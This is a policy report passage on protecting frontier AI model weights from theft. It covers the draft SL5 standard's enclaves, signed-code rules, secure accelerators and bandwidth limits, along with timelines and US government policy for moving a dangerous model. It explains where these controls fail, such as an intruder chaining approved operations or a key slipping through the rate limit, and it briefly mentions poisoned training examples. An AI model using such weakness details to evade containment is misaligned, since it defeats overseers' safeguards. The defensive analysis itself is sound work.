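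The biggest addition is the weight enclave, a smaller isolated network inside a site that is itself cut off from outside networks. The enclave contains the weights and every machine that needs direct access to them. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. To transfer large amounts of data between enclaves, staff must carry it on encrypted drives.

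A single enclave fits awkwardly with a cloud region, which uses several data centers in case one fails. A provider could put an enclave in each data center, but each would need its own copy of the weights, and training one model across several sites might become impractical. Thiergart and colleagues consider this an open question and speculate that staff could carry drives between sites once a day to exchange training updates.

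Machines in an enclave run only tested and signed programs from an approved list, and nobody can write and run code interactively there. This prevents researchers from running untested code next to the weights, but someone who now changes a line and reruns an experiment within a minute would have to wait for the change to be tested and signed. To limit the disruption, the draft allows looser rules for experiments that don't need the weights and run elsewhere on the site's network.

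Two people must approve the most sensitive operations on the weights or their encryption keys, and for operations on the weights, at least one must be a specially vetted custodian. The site can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret between them so that neither can act alone. The NSA adopted a similar rule after the Snowden leaks. Requiring two people would make theft by one administrator much harder, though two people working together could still get around the rule.

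The hardest addition to obtain may be a more secure accelerator. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose computer called the host controls the accelerators, so an intruder who takes over the host may be able to read what they hold. Under the draft, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The weights arrive at the accelerator encrypted, and the host can't read them.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
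3. It checks the signature on each piece of code before running it, and encrypts anything it sends to other accelerators.
4. It encrypts its results before it lets the host use that memory again.

An intruder might still be able to copy the weights by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest making the accelerator enforce an approved sequence, or merging the operations into larger blocks that engineers have checked. They aren't sure either method would work for all the jobs a developer needs to run.

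They also found that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected part of the host's processor for some of these functions, and commercial chipmakers don't claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks. Adding the missing features takes years because they have to be designed into the chip before it is manufactured. A region that has already installed thousands of accelerators can't add all the missing features with a software update.

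Experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the tasks they considered in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The industry evidently still has to complete this work, so an operator cannot assume it has this protection.

### How long it takes to copy one terabyte

If all these controls fail, the last defense in the draft is a limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. The limit is built into the hardware, so an intruder can't remove it by taking over a computer, and it works even if nobody notices the intruder.

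The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Copying one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, a realistic speed inside a data center. At 100 kilobits per second, it takes about two and a half years.

RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full files, because of rounding, partial theft and tricks that nobody has discovered yet. The last column of the table therefore gives the time to copy 100 gigabytes.

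| Speed limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (in effect, no limit) | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for one research server) | 285 years | 29 years |

For a thief to need at least two years to copy the useful 100 gigabytes, a developer would have to set the limit at about 13 kilobits per second. If each token of text takes four bytes, the model could send out about 400 tokens per second, or 35 million a day.

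That limit would give a thousand government analysts about 26,000 words each per day, which should be plenty if the answers are mostly text. A million customers of a commercial service would get about 26 words each, so a strict limit is practical for a government copy but would make a popular public product unusable.

A research team would fall in between. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only summaries of results. They haven't yet chosen a speed limit, and they warn that the method fails if the outputs a site needs are nearly as large as the model. RAND's experts argued heatedly about speed limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

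The calculation also covers only the network connection. A thief could carry the weights out on a drive, as the CIA's weak controls on removable drives would have allowed. Under the draft, large transfers require drives, so people would always have to guard a second way out of the site.

Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but a 256-bit key could pass through the 13-kilobit-per-second connection in about a fiftieth of a second. The speed limit would therefore not stop a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights and needed only the key.

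### Letting the company approve its own site

A government official decides whether a government SCIF meets the standard. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager would decide instead. RAND similarly didn't think SL5 required government accreditation.

Letting a company certify its own site would save time, since it wouldn't need a government sponsor or a place in an official's queue. But the certifying officer would work for a company that loses money while the site is closed. A government official has less reason to approve a weak site, although some approve systems after very little examination. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company's own certification would provide meaningful assurance.

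Realistic test attacks would be better evidence of security than a signature from either a company officer or a government official. Nevo proposed that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems every quarter. The agencies would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials, including techniques that commercial testers can't reproduce. A company officer who had to fix whatever the agencies found before signing could be more trustworthy than a busy official who had only read the documents.

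### Whether a suitable site exists

In 2025 Nevo judged that no existing facility or security plan could both allow full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against top-priority operations by the most capable states. The difficulty is in doing both at once. A drive in a safe at an intelligence agency might be very well defended, but nobody could use the model on it. A commercial data center allows full use of the model but is much easier to attack.

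Nevo wanted the government to start with small pilot sites that would run models but not do their main training. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Public evidence since then doesn't suggest that anyone has built one. The SL5 draft came out in March 2026 as version 0.1, and its task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. As of August 2026, NIST had only just published a first draft of its own analysis of AI data center security, according to a law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

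A government could have built a suitable site in secret. A small site for running models is plausible, since it might need only a megawatt or two. A secret site for frontier training is much less likely, because it would need hundreds of megawatts and a very large number of accelerators, both hard to hide.

### The copies outside

Even a perfectly secure classified region would protect only the copies inside it. Suppose a model's weights have a 10 percent chance of being stolen from the developer's own systems this year. If the developer puts another copy in a region that nobody can break into, the chance of theft is still 10 percent. If that copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, and the risks are independent, the total rises to 10.9 percent.

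The developer's own copies of the weights are probably easier to steal than the copies in these regions. Customers have to reach a commercial model over the internet, and RAND thought in 2024 that standard products and practices couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Nevo complained in 2025 that the leading companies weren't planning for such attackers. Google DeepMind's plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties called only for SL2, which doesn't cover organized criminals or insiders. OpenAI hadn't committed to concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their plans since.

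Developers can also lose track of copies, such as temporary ones that researchers forget to delete. RAND cites a breach at Uber in which attackers got user data from backups the company kept in a less secure environment than its main database.

One possible solution is to make every copy of the weights hard to steal, wherever it is. RAND proposed a sealed hardware module that would store the weights, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no way to send the weights out. If it worked, a developer could use the same protection on its commercial servers as in a classified region. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed such a tamper-proof module as something to design and build.

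Until such modules exist, a classified region can protect a developer's weights from theft only if the developer removes every copy elsewhere, including the ones that earn it money. Agencies using a government copy have less reason to worry about the others, because the region protects their analysts' questions and documents even if someone steals the weights from the developer.

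## How fast a dangerous model could be moved

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in December 2026, finds that it can do something alarming, and agrees with the government to move it out of reach of foreign spies. How long the move takes depends mostly on what people want to do with the model afterward. Locking the files in a government safe could take days, but it could take from a month to two and a half years before research could resume inside a secure site.

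### A timetable

The table gives estimates of the five delays in months, where zero means a few days or less. The estimates assume that everyone treats the job as urgent, that the developer already has a facility clearance, and that its staff apply for clearances on the first day. Case B, the emergency move, has two columns because the developer could either take over part of an existing classified region or convert one of its own data halls.

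| Delay, in months | A: government copy | B: existing region | B: converted hall | C: new campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–12 |
| Building | 0 | 0 | 6–24 | 24–36 |
| Computing capacity | 0–2 | 1–3 | 0–3 | 3–6 |
| Authorization | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 1–6 |
| Clearances (alongside the rest) | 0–1 | 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| Total | 0–6 | 1–8 | 6–31 | 29–60 |
| Longest delay | Authorization | Clearances | Building | Building |

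The total is the sum of the first four rows. Engineers can order chips during construction, and officials can review the security documents before the system is running, so the computing and authorization rows count only the time that remains after this overlap. Clearances are processed at the same time as everything else and affect the total only if they take longer than the other four delays combined.

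Most of the ranges come from the delays already measured. The one-month figure for a contract is the time JWCC companies have to accept an order, but contracting for a campus could take a year if a rival protests, as IBM did. The range for converting a hall is 6 to 24 months because even small SCIFs usually need six months and the usual estimate is 12 to 24. New AI suppliers reported in May 2026 that authorization took three months, though an official under orders could sign within days. Clearances take about a month if interim Secret ones are enough and eight months if the work requires Top Secret clearances with SCI access.

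The other figures are guesses, including all of those for computing capacity and the two to three years for building a campus. The campus figure seems reasonable compared with the 30 to 41 months planned for Australia's Top Secret cloud. The upper limit for a government copy is also close to the roughly seven months it took to deploy o3 at Los Alamos, where there was no emergency.

The quicker version of case B may not be available, because a research team might need tens of megawatts of AI chips and no cloud company has said publicly that its Secret or Top Secret regions have that much to spare. If they don't, the developer has to convert a hall, and it can't use the servers there while builders work on the walls. For 6 to 31 months, the model would either stay on less secure machines or be stored in a safe with nobody working on it.

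### Collecting the copies

None of the five delays includes the time needed to find and remove the other copies. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected them to confine weights to data centers over time. A company that hasn't done so could need weeks to search its machines and would have trouble proving that it had found every copy.

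Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, a developer trying to withdraw a dangerous model could not itself delete the copies that national security agencies already hold. The memorandum directs these agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on. It also directs them to start exchanging models across several secure networks. Both instructions make sense for an agency that doesn't want a supplier to cut it off in a war.

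The easiest time to move a model is therefore before anyone outside the company has it. In an executive order signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump directed officials to design a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before the developer gives them to other trusted partners. Thirty days is enough to put the weights in a safe or install a government copy. It is enough to move the research only if everything in the existing-region column goes as fast as possible, so in most cases the developer would also have to postpone the release.

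### The case for months

There are good reasons to think a move could be quick. American companies already have more than ten thousand secure areas, and the government has more. The Pentagon seems to approve AI models faster than it did in 2024. An emergency would also put the project at the front of every queue, and much of the time that clearances and authorizations take is spent waiting in queues.

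Construction can be fast too. In 2024 xAI turned a former appliance factory in Memphis into Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips. The company says this took 122 days, which suggests that a company with money, chips on order and an unusually determined owner can cut the wait for computing capacity to a few months.

Colossus doesn't show that anyone could build a secure campus in four months. The factory's shell was already standing, and xAI used mobile gas turbines on the site for some of the power. As an ordinary commercial data center, it needed no air gap or cleared operators, and no accrediting official had to approve the plans before work began. Suppose, generously, that the government found a similar factory, that the security work added only the six months a small SCIF takes, and that the contract and the authorization took a month each. The campus would then take about a year,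 instead of the 29 months at the low end of the table. That is probably close to the fastest possible, since securing a whole factory is a much larger job than securing a suite of offices.

The Pentagon gave a cloud service emergency approval during the pandemic. When its offices emptied in March 2020, the department quickly set up a version of Microsoft Teams for people working from home. Dana Deasy, then its chief information officer, said in mid-April that the service already had more than 900,000 accounts. The department allowed it only as a stopgap and closed it in June 2021, after setting up a permanent system with stronger security.

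Officials can move quickly when nobody could work otherwise. But the temporary service handled unclassified information and was a finished product that Microsoft already ran for millions of customers. The department could also limit the damage from a weak temporary system by telling people what not to type into it. A developer can't do that with model weights, which are all equally sensitive and have to be on the system from the first day.

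### The case for years

Thiergart and her colleagues on the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft SL5 standard, think the slowest parts of a secure site, including the buildings and the chips, are the ones that money and urgency do least to speed up. They warn that developers have to approach chipmakers while a new accelerator is still at the architecture stage. An emergency order could get a developer more of the chips on sale in 2026, but not better-protected ones.

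Staffing is another long-term problem. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that American clearance processes were too slow for the AI industry and that an extremely high proportion of its technical staff were not US citizens, though her figures were informal. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. The draft standard would partly solve the relocation problem by letting researchers work from an office elsewhere, such as San Francisco, over an encrypted link to the data center. But the office would have to meet the same physical standard as the data center, so the developer would have to finish a second secure building before research could resume.

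Once inside, the researchers would take longer to do ordinary tasks. If one of them wanted to test the model on new medical questions, the data would first go to a separate staging area. Software would screen it there for hidden attacks, such as examples planted to make the model misbehave, and a person might have to review anything suspicious before it could go further. The same would apply to training data, code and images. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best current screening methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so these checks would slow the team down without fully protecting the model.

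The slowdown matters most if the model is being moved because it is dangerous, since somebody then has to work out how to make it safer. Thiergart thought that the strict compartments of traditional secret programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Her open questions also included whether a developer could still run a model for users at SL5.

The two sides partly disagree about what a move should achieve. If the site has to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, it probably can't be ready before 2028, whatever the government spends. If it only has to be much safer than the model's current site, an ordinary classified region would probably be enough, and the developer could move there in months. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers had about reached SL2 and were working toward SL3, which is protection against criminal gangs and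 disgruntled employees. They may well have improved since, but for a developer near that level, waiting years for the more secure site would be a mistake.

### Preparing in advance

The Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Developers would do the slow work early and leave the inconvenient parts, such as disconnecting from the internet, until they are needed. The timetable suggests six months is about right, because if the developer has already finished the secure hall and vetted its staff, the other delays in the converted-hall column come to seven months at most.

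It is less certain whether 2028 or 2029 is early enough. In May 2025 Thiergart said the goal was to have the option within three years, and that the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two. Ten months later, she and her colleagues noted in their draft that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A developer could therefore be automating its research, the situation the standard was written for, before it had a secure place to do that work.

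The group has support inside the companies. Its technical task force of about 40 people in 2025 grew into a track of about 100, and the draft's named contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO. But they took part as individuals, and the draft doesn't commit either company to building anything.

Sella Nevo's plan, which the think tank Institute for Progress published, would give the government more of the work. The Defense Department or the Energy Department would pay for the inference-only pilot sites. Besides testing security equipment, the pilots would provide emergency hosting for models found after training to need protection. Until an emergency arose, they would run models for government clients so they wouldn't sit empty.

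A shelter of this kind would be fairly cheap to keep ready, since 100 servers need only about 1.5 megawatts. It would suit a developer that wanted to stop a theft while government specialists questioned the model and tested what it could do. It would be much less useful to a team of 200 that wanted to keep improving the model, because that work would probably need far more computing power. Nevo also proposed a study of which existing government and commercial buildings could be converted. The study would be a cheap first step and could replace several guesses in the table with real figures.

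The Trump administration adopted part of this agenda in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. The plan's standard is close to SL5, since the sites must resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The plan also asked NIST to write new technical standards for such sites with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). Because these data centers would be for the government's own use, the plan is closer to a large number of government copies than to a refuge for a developer and its researchers.

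### What had happened by late 2026

Progress since then has mostly been limited to documents. The White House science office was responsible for overseeing the plan, but in January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) was still asking how it was coordinating with the agencies. NIST released its first draft on AI data center security 13 months after the plan.

The June memorandum set the firmest deadlines. The roadmap for secure AI computing facilities was due in early September. The partnerships to help companies secure their models were due in early October, as was a joint strategy from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the NSA setting basic security practices for AI. The White House did not require the roadmap to be published, so agencies may have plans that outsiders haven't seen. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that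 the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. A secret plan could shorten the contract and authorization delays, but it could do little about the building delay unless construction had also started.

The proposal in Congress closest to Nevo's came from Representative Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who offered an amendment to the annual defense bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Houchin, 2026) would have the Pentagon build and test prototypes of highly secure AI data centers, including clusters that can run a model but prevent anyone from extracting its weights. The Pentagon would also have to estimate the cost of building full sites or converting existing ones, and judge whether current security rules are enough for AI used in classified work.

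Houchin's program was offered as an amendment and may not be in the final bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. The two chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it. Even if the program became law at the end of 2026, the Pentagon would have until mid-2027 to brief Congress on it and until the end of that year to report the results. Construction of a full-scale site would come after that, so the program fits the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 only if everything goes well.

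Other members of Congress want more checks on data centers, at least on military land, which would otherwise be an attractive place for a secure campus because it already has fences and guards. The House version of the defense spending bill calls for scrutiny of data centers proposed for bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The previous year's defense act already directed the Pentagon to consider the energy needs of such sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. These precautions are reasonable for projects that can strain a local power grid, but they could delay construction further unless Congress makes an exception for emergencies.

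### Who would pay

Nobody has publicly set aside money for a shelter. The June memorandum makes the secure facilities depend on funding from Congress, and Houchin's amendment calls for budgets but provides no money. Nevo wants the government to own the full-scale sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, and private partners to help run them, as they do at the national laboratories.

Developers could afford at least a small site, and they have some reason to protect an expensive model. Nevo argues in the IFP proposal that they will still spend too little, because a theft would mostly harm other people and a company that pays for security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. Thiergart suggested that the government could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach SL4 or SL5. That could work well for a new campus, where power is often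 the main constraint, but it would help less with a shelter that needs only a megawatt or two.

An emergency move would also cost the developer its income from the model while customers couldn't use it. None of these proposals includes compensation. A company that expected to lose billions of dollars in sales would have a strong reason to conclude that its new model wasn't dangerous enough to move.

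### Who could order a move

Under the June 2 order, the director of the NSA identifies the models most likely to need moving. The director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that is dangerous for another reason, such as skill in designing biological weapons, might not qualify.

The designation does not include the power to relocate a model. Developers choose whether to take part, and the White House said the section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would go further by making reporting and monitoring compulsory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). A duty to report a dangerous model would give the government earlier warning,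 but it would not require anyone to move the model.

The administration chose the voluntary approach again in September, when Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

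Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His office also writes the rules for SCIFs and for authorizing intelligence systems, which a shelter would have to meet. Having one official in both roles should help if a developer agrees to move, because he could press for a site, a waiver and an authorization at once.

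If the developer refused, the government would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. The president could probably use it to get a shelter its chips and electrical equipment sooner, but it is much less clear that it could be used to make a developer hand over or delete its own copies of a model. A developer that objected would presumably go to court. Classifying the weights wouldn't easily solve the problem, because officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it.

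The government could also threaten a developer's contracts. Under the June memorandum, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year where national security requires them. The Pentagon had already used such pressure on Anthropic, and by September it had removed most of the Claude models from its systems, but this did not affect where Anthropic kept the original weights.
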